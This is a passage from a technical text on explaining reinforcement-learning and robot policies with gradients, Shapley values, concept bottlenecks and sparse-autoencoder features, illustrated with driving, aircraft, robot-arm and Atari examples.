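### Correcting the slope for curvature

A cheaper alternative to following the whole line is to measure how fast the slopes are changing at the start. Zhang and Wang developed this correction for attribution patching, in which $\delta$ is the change in one internal activation. The mathematics is the same if $\delta = x' - x$ is a change in the observation:

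$$u' - u = \nabla u \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi$$

The first term is the usual estimate from the starting slopes. $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes with each input. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the line, the remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, so it shrinks quickly as $\delta$ gets smaller.

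A policy with 6,400 input pixels has a Hessian with 41 million entries, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. The program computes the gradient and keeps a record of the computation. It then differentiates the single number $\nabla u \cdot \delta$ with respect to the inputs, treating $\delta$ as constant. The result is the *Hessian-vector product* $H\delta$, and half its dot product with $\delta$ is the correction. This takes two backward passes instead of one. Zhang and Wang measured a running time 2.8 times as long on a language model with 410 million parameters.

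When several concepts change together, the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i (H\delta)_i$ to concept $i$'s first-order score. This splits each interaction equally between the two concepts involved. For a quadratic function, the corrected scores equal those given by integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the line into $K$ parts and apply the correction in each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. They tested the method by comparing its estimates with the true effects of activation patching. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

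| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who received an object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, who received an object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who received an object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
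| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The gains vary widely, and errors on factual recall stay large with every method. With equal compute, five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. For the Pythia model, a single correction more than doubled the error because the activation changed too much for a quadratic approximation to be accurate.

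The hazard example has the same problem. The starting slopes predict a change of −0.253, and the correction adds −0.517. The total, −0.770, is much further from the true change of −0.319 than the uncorrected estimate is. Taking five smaller steps gives −0.336. Integrated gradients with ten midpoints takes about as much computation as the five steps and gives −0.320.

Zhang and Wang's main argument for their method is that it takes less compute than integrated gradients. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the Llama model, because it follows a separate path for every attention head. Explaining an action change requires only one path, and each gradient along it covers all the concepts at once, so their method's advantage mostly disappears.

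The correction is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its magnitude by that of the first-order estimate to get a *reliability score*, where a value near 1 means that curvature could change the size or even the sign of the estimate. In the hazard example, the score is about 2. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The curvature has to be computed for the whole network, because it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component alone and almost uncorrelated with it. AtP*, which recomputes a single softmax, therefore corrects only part of the error.

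### Shapley values for agents

For $n$ concepts, the Shapley value of concept $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $C$ runs over all sets of concepts that do not contain $i$. To explain an action change, $v(C)$ can be the action when the concepts in $C$ have their new values and the rest keep their old ones. This requires running the policy on every combination, which means 16 runs for the four motorway inputs, 1,024 for ten concepts and more than a billion for 30. Integrated gradients with 50 steps costs as much as 100 to 150 runs, however many concepts there are. The exact Shapley value is thus the cheaper of the two for up to six or seven concepts.

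Research on reinforcement learning mostly uses a different $v(C)$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the features outside $C$ as unknown instead of giving them old values. Its $v(C)$ is the policy's action averaged over all the states the agent visits in which the features in $C$ have their present values. With no features known, $v(C)$ is the agent's average action, so the scores explain why the present action differs from that average.

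To show what this assumption entails, they use the example of a vehicle that follows road signs giving a direction and a distance. It meets two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction, the vehicle turns right with probability 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Direction and distance each get 0.25, half of the difference, because either one identifies the junction and therefore the turn. The scores would be the same for a vehicle that reads only the arrow.

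The alternative is to fill in unknown features with values from other states, regardless of the known features. A distance that the policy ignores then always gets zero credit, but the calculation includes signs that the vehicle never meets, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because, they argue, the response to an undefined state is uninterpretable and trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. Their choice is sensible for predicting what the agent will do from partial information, but it is a poor way to find out which inputs the policy uses, since an ignored input can receive half the credit (the next section discusses correlated concepts).

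Conditional averages also require more computation, because each of the $2^n$ combinations needs an average over states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from partial observations and another to output the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states took about 1.2 million training updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, and the second network's low training error shows only that it matches the first network.

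After this training, an explanation takes a single forward pass, but both networks need further training whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek also say that continuous states remain an unsolved problem, because an agent's stored experience covers them too sparsely to estimate the averages. This limits the method's use for cars and robots, whose observations are mostly continuous.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) apply the conditional definition to larger problems in *ReShap*. They compress Atari frames to 16 features, run each trained agent for 1,000 episodes and compute Shapley values for the states it visits. Even with 16 features, each state has 65,536 feature combinations. In LunarLander, whose eight inputs are physical quantities, vertical speed had the largest average score for all three learning algorithms, which makes sense for a landing craft. The Atari features have no names,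 so their scores are hard to interpret.

One of the learning algorithms produced Atari agents that took the same action in every state. Their Shapley values were close to zero because the baseline is the agent's average action, and these agents never differed from it. Qian and colleagues also fitted simple models, such as decision trees, that often scored nearly as well in the games as the original agents. Those game scores do not validate the Shapley values, because the simple models learned from the agents' actions without using the attributions.

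### Observations that never occur

Points on the straight line between two observations may be impossible in the world. If an input is 1 when a traffic light is red and 0 otherwise, integrated gradients evaluates the policy at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where training never determined its behaviour. This can change the scores without affecting anything the car does. Let $z$ be the light and $c$ the closing speed, and suppose the network's braking includes the term

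$$0.5\, z(1-z)\, c$$

The term is zero whenever $z$ is 0 or 1, so it can't be detected from real observations. But if the light turns red while closing speed rises by 6 metres per second, the term adds 0.5 metres per second squared to the attribution of closing speed and subtracts the same amount from the light's attribution. The total is still correct, so checking the residual does not detect the error.

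Shapley values that combine old and new inputs avoid fractional lights but create other impossible observations, such as an empty road with a car approaching at 4 metres per second. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* raises this objection to Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues object similarly to explaining agents with random perturbations. Averaging over visited states, as Beechey and colleagues do, keeps the observations real but credits inputs that the policy ignores.

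Agents, unlike image classifiers, record the observations between the start and the end, so gradients can be integrated along this recorded path instead of a straight line to a baseline. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) do this in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They train teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, where a central network estimates the team's future reward. They divide this estimate among the agents by integrating along the actual observations and actions to the end of the battle, with a straight line between each consecutive pair. They criticise the zero baseline because a straight line to it does not reflect how features really change.

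On one difficult map, Yang and colleagues' agents won 85 percent of battles in the median run, compared with 16 percent for the best earlier method. On three easier maps, the agents did slightly worse than that method. Five integration steps between consecutive observations worked about as well as 25. The researchers did not compare the recorded path with a straight line in an otherwise identical system, so we can't tell from the win rates how much the path contributed.

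A recorded path also makes the explanation depend on history. If the car ahead turned off before the pedestrian appeared, the scores are −0.943 and +0.624. If the pedestrian appeared first, they are −0.315 and −0.0035. The policy has no memory, so it takes the same two actions in both cases. The scores describe what happened during the drive well, but they don't describe how the policy compares the two observations.

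Other methods compute a path instead of recording one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several. One stays close to realistic data as represented by a generative model. This directly addresses the objection that points on the path may be unrealistic, but it makes the scores depend on the quality of that model. Another first moves the inputs that have small derivatives. This is meant to reduce noise, but nothing in its rule keeps the points realistic.

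Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, use the network's Jacobian to choose a path and propose a stricter form of completeness that rules out cancellation between features. Ruling out cancellation is less desirable when explaining actions, because opposing influences are often real. The car's departure and the pedestrian's arrival changed braking in opposite directions, and an explanation should be able to show that.

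With only a few named concepts, it is practical to compute the scores along several paths and check whether they agree. If they do, the impossible points made little difference. Otherwise, one can insert recorded observations between the two end points, which keeps each line short, or report the range of scores. The pedestrian's scores range from −0.0035 to +0.624, so no single number represents them well.

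## From raw inputs to named concepts

In the hazard examples, each concept had its own number in the policy. When a policy receives only camera images, we have to decide where in the network a concept such as "pedestrian" is represented before we can attribute an action to it, and the derivative depends on that choice.

### Three places for a concept

If the concept is an input, its slope is an entry of the policy Jacobian, $\partial u / \partial x_i$, as in the motorway example.

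In a *concept bottleneck*, one part of the network predicts the concepts from the observation, $c = g(x)$, and another part, the *head*, computes the action from those predictions alone, $u = h(c)$. The slope for concept $j$ is $\partial h / \partial c_j$, and the chain rule connects it to the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_i}$$

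A camera-based policy might predict the gap and the closing speed, then brake by the linear rule from the first section. Its concept slopes would still be −0.05 for the gap and 0.3 for the closing speed, however complicated the slopes for individual pixels are.

A concept can also be a direction in the activations of an ordinary layer. Let $z$ be the layer's activations and $d$ a vector of length 1. A small step along $d$ changes the action at the rate $\nabla_z u \cdot d$. The direction may come from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from $z$. It may also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

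$$z \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial \alpha_i} = \nabla_z u \cdot d_i$$

Each pair of a direction $d_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i$ is a *feature*, and most strengths are zero at any moment. The derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ holds the other features fixed, along with the part of $z$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In a concept bottleneck, the observation can affect the action only through the concept predictions, whereas a concept direction that a probe finds in the activations may not affect the action at all. The probe may predict "pedestrian" perfectly from information that the later layers ignore, in which case the action's derivative along that direction, $\nabla_z u \cdot d$, is zero.

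### Concepts defined by a separate function

Many concepts are not a single direction. Time to collision, for example, is the gap divided by the closing speed. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, allow a concept to be any differentiable function $g$ of the inputs or activations. For one concept, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CG} = \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla u}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

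A small step $t\,\nabla g$, in the direction that raises the concept fastest, raises the concept by $t \lVert \nabla g \rVert^2$ and changes the action by $t\,\nabla g \cdot \nabla u$. Dividing the change in the action by the change in the concept gives the change in the action per unit of the concept, $\nabla g \cdot \nabla u / \lVert \nabla g \rVert^2$.

In the motorway example, the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 4 metres per second, so the time to collision is 7.5 seconds. The slope of time to collision is 0.25 with respect to the gap and −1.875 with respect to closing speed. The corresponding slopes of braking are −0.05 and 0.3. The Concept Gradient is therefore (−0.0125 − 0.5625) / 3.578, or about −0.16, which means that one more second to collision goes with about 0.16 metres per second squared less braking.

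This number depends on what produces the extra second. Braking falls at a rate of 0.20 if only the gap grows, and at a rate of 0.16 if only the closing speed drops. The formula combines these two rates in proportions that depend on the units of the inputs. It gives −0.18 when both inputs are measured in standard deviations, and −0.20 when the gap is measured in kilometres. Bai and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many local mappings from a concept back to the inputs, and choose the one that changes nothing irrelevant to the concept. They note that the result depends on how the input is represented, and a layer of activations has no natural units.

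The older alternative is the *concept activation vector*, introduced by Kim and others in 2018. It fits one direction $v$ that separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and scores the concept by $\nabla u \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. If the concept is linear, this score has the same sign as the Concept Gradient but a different scale, which can reverse the ranking of concepts. Bai and colleagues give the example $y = 0.1x_0 + x_1$, where the two inputs are the concepts and a hidden layer stores the first one divided by 100. At that layer, the vector method gives scores of 10 and 1, while the Concept Gradient recovers the correct slopes, 0.1 and 1.

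For a curved concept, a fixed direction is wrong for most observations. When the closing speed drops from 4 to 2 metres per second, the slope of time to collision with respect to closing speed quadruples from −1.875 to −7.5, while the slope with respect to the gap only doubles, so the concept's direction changes. Bai and colleagues measured the error from using a fixed direction on a network that added two sine-shaped concepts in known proportions. The mean squared error in the estimated slopes was 0.0036 for their method and at least 0.035 for linear directions, regardless of which hidden layer was used.

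They also tested the method on a bird classifier, using 112 attributes, such as bill shape, as concepts. Of the attributes that people marked as present, 98 percent were among the 30 highest-scoring concepts, compared with 73 percent for linear directions. This test rewards a method for finding attributes the bird has, even if the classifier doesn't use them. If the classifier recognised a species from only two attributes, a method that correctly singled out those two could score worse.

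### Correlated concepts

The general formula handles several concepts together by replacing the division with a matrix pseudo-inverse, $\nabla g^{+}\,\nabla u$, where $\nabla g$ has one column per concept. Scoring concepts together can give very different results from scoring them separately. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with $y = x_0 + x_1$ and the overlapping concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$, which score 1 and 1.09 separately but −9 and 10 together.

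Both calculations are correct. The joint score describes raising $c_0$ while $c_1$ stays fixed, which requires lowering $x_1$ by 10 for each unit increase in $x_0$. The separate score describes a change in which $c_1$ rises too. The same distinction applied to own speed and closing speed in the motorway example.

On the birds, joint calculation placed only 31 percent of the marked attributes in the top 30, barely more than the 27 percent expected from a random order. Bai and colleagues prefer separate scores because they agree better with human labels. For a policy, the choice between joint and separate scores should depend on which changes can happen. Some concepts cannot vary independently. For example, an aircraft that starts to climb must stop diving, so it makes sense to measure the effect of replacing "dive" with "climb".

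Correlation also makes it hard to learn from recorded data which concept a policy uses. If pedestrians appear only at crossings during training, probes for "pedestrian" and "crossing" can have nearly the same direction. The gradient along that direction then shows that something about the scene affects braking, but not whether the car brakes for people or would also brake at an empty crossing.

### A concept wrapper in a real car

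A bottleneck builds the concepts into the policy, so there is no need to search for directions. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this for the planner of a Motional robotaxi. The planner compares possible trajectories by giving each a reward. Their *concept-wrapper network*, CW-Net, predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist" from the planner's internal activations and calculates the reward from those concepts alone. It learns to imitate the original planner's choices and displays the active concepts while the car drives.

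The planner picks the trajectory with the highest reward, so the natural target for an attribution is the difference in reward between that trajectory and an alternative. The display instead shows which concepts the network detects, which is simpler.

Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a real car with a safety driver. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reported the work's publication in *Nature* in September 2026. According to the article, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car. Knowing this, the driver could slow down or take over earlier in similar situations.

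The case also shows a limit of attributing a planner's output. The stop came from outside the planner, so the gradient of the planner's reward could not explain it. The useful information was the absence of a concept the driver expected.

In a study with 120 participants, and in later online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. This is good evidence that the display is useful, but weaker evidence that the displayed concepts cause the car's decisions, because a concept that is only correlated with a decision can also help people predict it.

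Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because of the system's design, in which the reward comes only from the concepts. This claim does not cover the demonstration where the display showed "close to another vehicle", which used a variant that ran alongside the planner without controlling it. The concept predictions were also far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.31. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected, and its maximum is 1.) MIT News describes the published version's training set as 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, which should help with rare concepts. But even perfect predictions would not show whether the car acts for the displayed reasons.

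### Accurate concepts that do not explain the action

A concept predictor usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. The display shows the concept if the score exceeds 0.5, but the head receives the score itself. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is at least 0.95 whenever a pedestrian is present. With no pedestrian, it is 0.02 when the gap to the car ahead is long and 0.06 when the gap is short. The head sets the car's deceleration, in metres per second squared, to 100 times this score, up to a limit of 8.

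This concept predictor is always right. The car brakes fully for pedestrians, and it brakes at 2 for a long gap and 6 for a short one. But information about the gap reaches the brakes only through the "pedestrian" concept, which the display shows as absent. If the network also has an accurate "short gap" concept, the display will show it even though the head doesn't use it. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. All information still passes through the concepts, but their names no longer describe it.

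Both problems in this example show up in the gradient but not in measurements of concept accuracy. Braking has a slope of 100 with respect to the "pedestrian" score even on an empty road, and a slope of zero with respect to "short gap".

### Training the concepts to carry the action

Rountree and colleagues designed their wrapper, CCW-Net, to reduce leakage. It keeps the original policy frozen and replaces each concept's single number with a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how it is present. For example, the vectors for a steep climb and a shallow one can point in different directions. Training pushes the length towards zero when a concept is absent, so the vector can then carry little information. The attention head described earlier computes the action from these vectors.

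Three more training penalties concern the head's output. Let $h(\mathbf{0})$ be the output with every concept vector at zero, and $\Delta_j$ the change in output from switching on concept $j$ alone.

- *Necessity*: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one typical of its presence should not change the output. A separate generative model supplies the replacement.
- *Sufficiency*: $h(\mathbf{0})$ plus the $\Delta_j$ of all present concepts should equal the action of the expert that the wrapper imitates.
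- *Independence*: the $\Delta_j$ of all concepts should add up to the full change, $h(c) - h(\mathbf{0})$.

Independence rules out the interaction between the hazards in the two-hazard policy. With ratings of 2 and 1, the policy's output before tanh is 1.731. The car ahead alone gives 1.762 and the pedestrian alone gives 0.731, which add up to 2.493. The penalty would push the network to remove the difference of 0.762. This makes attributions simpler but also discourages legitimate interactions, such as braking earlier for a given gap when the road is wet.

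The necessity penalty could train away responses that an engineer wants to see when concepts can appear in any combination. For example, if no pedestrian is present, the penalty discourages the head from reacting when someone switches the "pedestrian" concept on, although a safe driver would brake. The problem is milder in the aircraft task because the concepts come in exclusive pairs. Switching on "dive" during a climb creates a combination that never occurs, which the head can learn to ignore.

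### Measuring the effect of a concept

To check the result, Rountree and colleagues use a measure that is separate from these penalties. In the aircraft task, one aircraft follows another, pointing either ahead of it ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit") while climbing or diving. Exactly two of the four concepts are present at any time. The measure works as follows:

1. Take one set of test observations with lead pursuit and climb, and another with lag pursuit and climb.
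2. For each observation, find similar flight situations in both sets and take the concept vectors that the network computed for them.
3. Build mixed sets of vectors, some from the first set and some from the second, and run only the head on them.
4. Change the vectors from the first set to the second, one group at a time, and record how far the output moves each time. Lead and lag change together, so that no mixture has an impossible pair of labels. Average over all orders, which gives Shapley values.

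Dive is absent in both sets, so any effect of its vector is leakage. Repeating the comparison with climb and dive swapped gives the effects of the lead and lag vectors while the lead and lag labels stay the same. The reported figure is the share of these effects that belongs to concepts that are present.

| | Aircraft: share of present concepts | Aircraft: action error | Driving game: share of present concept | Driving game: action error |
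|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects spread evenly | 50% | – | 33% | – |
| CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CCW-Net without the penalties | 88.1% | 0.124 | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 0.125 | 89.8% | 0.0419 |

The earlier wrapper scored no better than an attribution that spreads the effects evenly over all concepts. Yet in the aircraft task it predicted pursuit with 91 percent accuracy, and climbing and diving with 98 percent. These figures come from CW-Nets that Rountree and colleagues trained for the two simulated tasks, so they do not measure the network in the Motional car. But they show that the CW-Net design does not by itself ensure that the displayed concepts are the ones that matter to the network's actions.

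Most of the improvement comes from the new architecture. The penalties add about six percentage points in the aircraft task, where the confidence intervals barely overlap, and about two in the driving game, where the difference could be due to chance. Adding similar penalties to the old architecture left it at 51.7 percent in the aircraft task and almost doubled its action error.

In the driving game, both networks could complete the track, but CCW-Net's action error was 28 times that of CW-Net. CCW-Net used single-entry vectors in that task. Giving each vector 16 entries and widening the encoder reduced the error to 0.0025, but the share fell to 75.3 percent. Larger concept vectors help the network reproduce the policy but also allow more leakage.

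The measure behind the 94.5 percent figure is best understood as a test of leakage, since it shows whether the network uses absent concepts to carry information. The figure is not the share of the pitch and roll commands that the concepts explain, because in the aircraft task it leaves out the effect of the concept that changes, which may be much larger. It is also a ratio, so it does not measure absolute size.

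### What label noise does

When 10 percent of the concept labels were wrong, the share for present concepts in the aircraft task fell from 94.5 to 70.4 percent. With a wider encoder, it fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent. Monitoring concept accuracy would not have revealed this drop, because the accuracy of the pursuit concepts only fell from 96.4 to 96.2 percent.

A likely reason is that noisy labels keep the vectors of absent concepts from shrinking to zero. If one label in ten is wrong, the best prediction for an absent concept is about 0.1. That is below 0.5, so the concept still counts as correctly predicted, but a 16-entry vector of length 0.1 can carry a lot of information, as the "pedestrian" scores of 0.02 and 0.06 did.

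Two other results fit this explanation. Wrong labels also reduced the share sharply, from 88.1 to 59.6 percent, in networks trained without the three penalties, so they cannot do harm only through the penalties. Labelling only a tenth of the data, but correctly, gave a share of 93.3 percent, only slightly below the 97.3 percent reached with all the labels. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore do better to check a small number of labels carefully than to collect many unreliable ones.

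### Missing and meaningless concepts

A list of concepts will rarely include everything that a policy uses. When Rountree and colleagues removed "lag pursuit" from the list, the action error stayed at 0.123. The policy still needed that information, so the remaining concepts must have carried it in addition to what their names describe. The share for present concepts fell to 79.9 percent, but it remained at 94.6 percent when they removed "dive", which a network can largely infer from the absence of "climb". A high share therefore does not prove that the list is complete.

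Adding a placebo concept produced an even clearer failure. In networks trained without the penalties, the placebo carried 98.2 percent of the measured effect, although action error and the accuracy of the real concepts were as good as before. The penalties reduced the placebo's share to 28.2 percent. This is the paper's best evidence for the penalties, but also a reason for caution, because more than a quarter of the effect still ran through a meaningless concept.

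Poor performance can also reveal a missing concept if the bottleneck is narrow enough. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun et al., 2026) trains teams of agents for StarCraft battles through a bottleneck of learned concepts. With only eight concepts, performance dropped sharply on one of the hardest maps, while 24 concepts gave much better results in complex battles. If a policy performs just as well without a concept, it is worth checking which of the remaining concepts replaced it.

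A simple check is to train a second model to predict the policy's action from the concept labels alone. If this model does much worse than the bottleneck, the bottleneck's concept values contain information that the labels lack. This would show that the concept list is incomplete or the labels are too coarse, but it wouldn't identify the missing concept.

### Features that point the wrong way

Bottlenecks require training a new network around the policy. The alternative is to find features in the original network and name each one according to when it is active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to diagnose failures in vision-language-action models. Its method, MIND, trains a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations and names each feature from a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper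 closes next" or "arm moves along +x next".

A feature is named after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the time that the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5 percent of the time that the concept is true. Both conditions must also hold on episodes that were not used to choose the name.

Ahmed and colleagues then test whether the feature affects the policy's actions by *clamping* it, which means holding it at a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the concept's direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

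In π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, the features moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction:

| Intervention in π0.5 | Share of steps along +x without it | With it | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the feature named "+x" | 36% | 6% | 48% |
| Clamp a feature labelled "−x" | 36% | 100% | 22% |
| Push activations along the gradient | 38% | 88% | – |

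The gradient had the right sign. Ahmed and colleagues differentiated the action with respect to the activations and compared this gradient with the directions that predict each move. All nine named features they tested, sums of related features, and four supervised probes had negative cosines with the gradient, ranging from −0.08 to −0.26, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. These directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but two random directions in the 1,024-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so the consistent negative sign is hard to explain by chance.

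The features that did push the arm along +x would have failed the naming rule. Of the 20 features that aligned best with the gradient, 14 were labeled "−x", but that concept was true only 4 to 37 percent of the time they were active. The feature with the largest effect on an action can therefore be a poor predictor of it. Clamping one of these features steered the arm but also reduced the robot's task success from 100 percent to zero.

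An activation can predict the action well even though raising it lowers the action. Suppose a layer represents a planned movement $m$ in two activations, $z_1 = 2m$ and $z_2 = m$, and the next layer computes the action as $u = z_1 - z_2$. The action equals $m$, so $z_2$ predicts it perfectly. But the action's slope with respect to $z_2$ is −1, so raising $z_2$ alone lowers the action. $z_2$ correlates positively with the action because $z_1$ changes in the same direction by twice as much.

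Something similar may happen in π0.5, which produces its actions by refining a noisy draft over several steps. A feature that represents the current draft would predict the final action well. If the network uses that feature to compute the remaining correction, then raising it would reduce the correction and move the action the other way. This explanation is plausible because, in a version of π0.5 on a physical robot, the action being produced accounted for more than half of the variance in the relevant activations at the last step. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the inversion more generally to how the policy encodes its decisions, since it also appears in probes trained with labels.

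Given this finding, a correlational name can support the claim that a π0.5 feature is active when the arm is about to move along +x, but not the claim that the feature causes the movement. An engineer who suppressed the feature to prevent the movement might cause the movement instead. A feature's name should therefore come with the sign of its gradient for the action in question, and ideally with the result of an intervention. OpenVLA's signs were correct, but other policies should still be checked.

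Names based on correlation are still enough for some purposes, such as detecting failures. In simulation, a monitor based on the named features of π0.5 ranked failed episodes above successful ones 99.1 percent of the time. Detecting a failure requires only that the features behave differently when the robot fails, regardless of how they affect the arm's movement.

### Naming learned concepts in teams of agents

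Sun and colleagues use gradients to choose the names themselves. Their bottleneck has no concept labels. Each agent learns a set of concept vectors, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the agent's observation from them. To interpret concept $i$, they measure how strongly it affects the reconstruction of each part $f_j$ of the observation, such as an enemy's state or the agent's own health:

$$G_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Recon}_{f_j}}{\partial c_i} \right\rVert_1$$

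They then match each part of the observation to a different concept, choosing the matches whose entries have the largest sum. In one battle, the concept matched to a particular enemy became much more active just as the agents began a coordinated counter-attack.

The matching can produce misleading names. Suppose concept A scores 5.0 for an enemy's health and 4.9 for an ally's position, while concept B scores 4.8 and 0.1. Matching A with the ally and B with the enemy gives a total of 9.7, compared with 5.1 for the reverse. Concept A is therefore named after the ally's position, although its score for the enemy's health is slightly higher. Sun and colleagues show the whole matrix, which makes such cases visible. The scores also depend on the units of each observed quantity.

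A more basic limit is that $G$ contains derivatives of the reconstructed observation, not of the action. It describes what information a concept holds, but the policy may hardly use that information or may respond to it in either direction. The missing derivative is easy to obtain because each agent estimates the value of every action from a weighted sum of its concept vectors. One backward pass from the difference between two action values gives the influence of each concept on that difference. The pass should also differentiate through the weights, because they depend on the concepts of the whole team, which include information missing from the agent's own observation and therefore from $G$.

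## What gradient maps showed about game-playing agents

Researchers tested attribution maps of policies mainly on Atari games, because the agents learn from raw pixels and people can easily follow the game. The maps helped researchers find a memorised strategy, programming errors and a harmful dependence on the colour of bricks. Researchers also used the maps to support claims about what an agent was trying to do, but several of these claims failed when someone tested them by changing the game.

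### From Jacobian maps to blurred frames

Wang, Schaul and colleagues interpreted their maps for the driving game Enduro as showing that the branch that estimates how good the situation is had learned to respond to the road, while the branch that compares actions responded only when cars were immediately ahead, to avoid collisions. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by moving a car.

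Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps hard to read. The gradient gives the direction in which a change of pixels raises the output fastest, and moving a frame in that direction tends to produce an image that the game would never show. They therefore measured the effect of a change that is easier to picture. Their program blurs a small patch around the pixel $(i, j)$, runs the policy again and computes

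$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(x) - z(\tilde{x}_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits, $x$ the original frame and $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ the blurred one. Blurring the ball, for instance, makes its position less certain. The program repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for an 80-by-80 frame, whereas a gradient map takes one backward pass.

The resulting maps highlight recognisable objects such as the ball or the paddle, but they omit some of the information in a gradient. Squaring the difference removes its sign. A blur that raises all logits equally gets a high score even though it doesn't change the action probabilities. Blurring also leaves a uniformly black area unchanged, so the map can't show whether the policy would react if something appeared there.

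In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works only because the opponent is predictable. They did not test this against a less predictable opponent.

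One test had a known answer. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. For a control group, the hint pixels were random. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human level, and their play looked the same. The maps differed between the groups in all three games, because only the first group depended on the hints.

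The difference was also visible to non-experts. Of 31 students who watched both agents play Breakout, 48 percent thought the agent using hints had the more robust strategy, and 35 percent chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with the maps added, 26 percent chose the agent using hints and 58 percent chose the control. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the agents twice. A planted cue that reveals the correct action is also easier to spot than most real faults.

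### A memorised strategy in Seaquest

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six gradient-based methods on agents for Breakout and for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots fish and rescues divers. They considered plain gradients poorly suited to debugging because the maps were so noisy. The clearest maps came from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative signals at each activation function during the backward pass. These maps no longer show the derivative of the policy, so they do not predict how the action responds to a change in the input.

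Guided backpropagation also had a poor reputation, because Adebayo and others had found in 2018 that its maps of image classifiers stayed much the same when they randomised the trained weights, as if the method merely detected edges. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game agents because their maps changed with how well an agent had trained. This is weaker evidence than repeating the randomisation test would have been, but they did find real problems using the maps.

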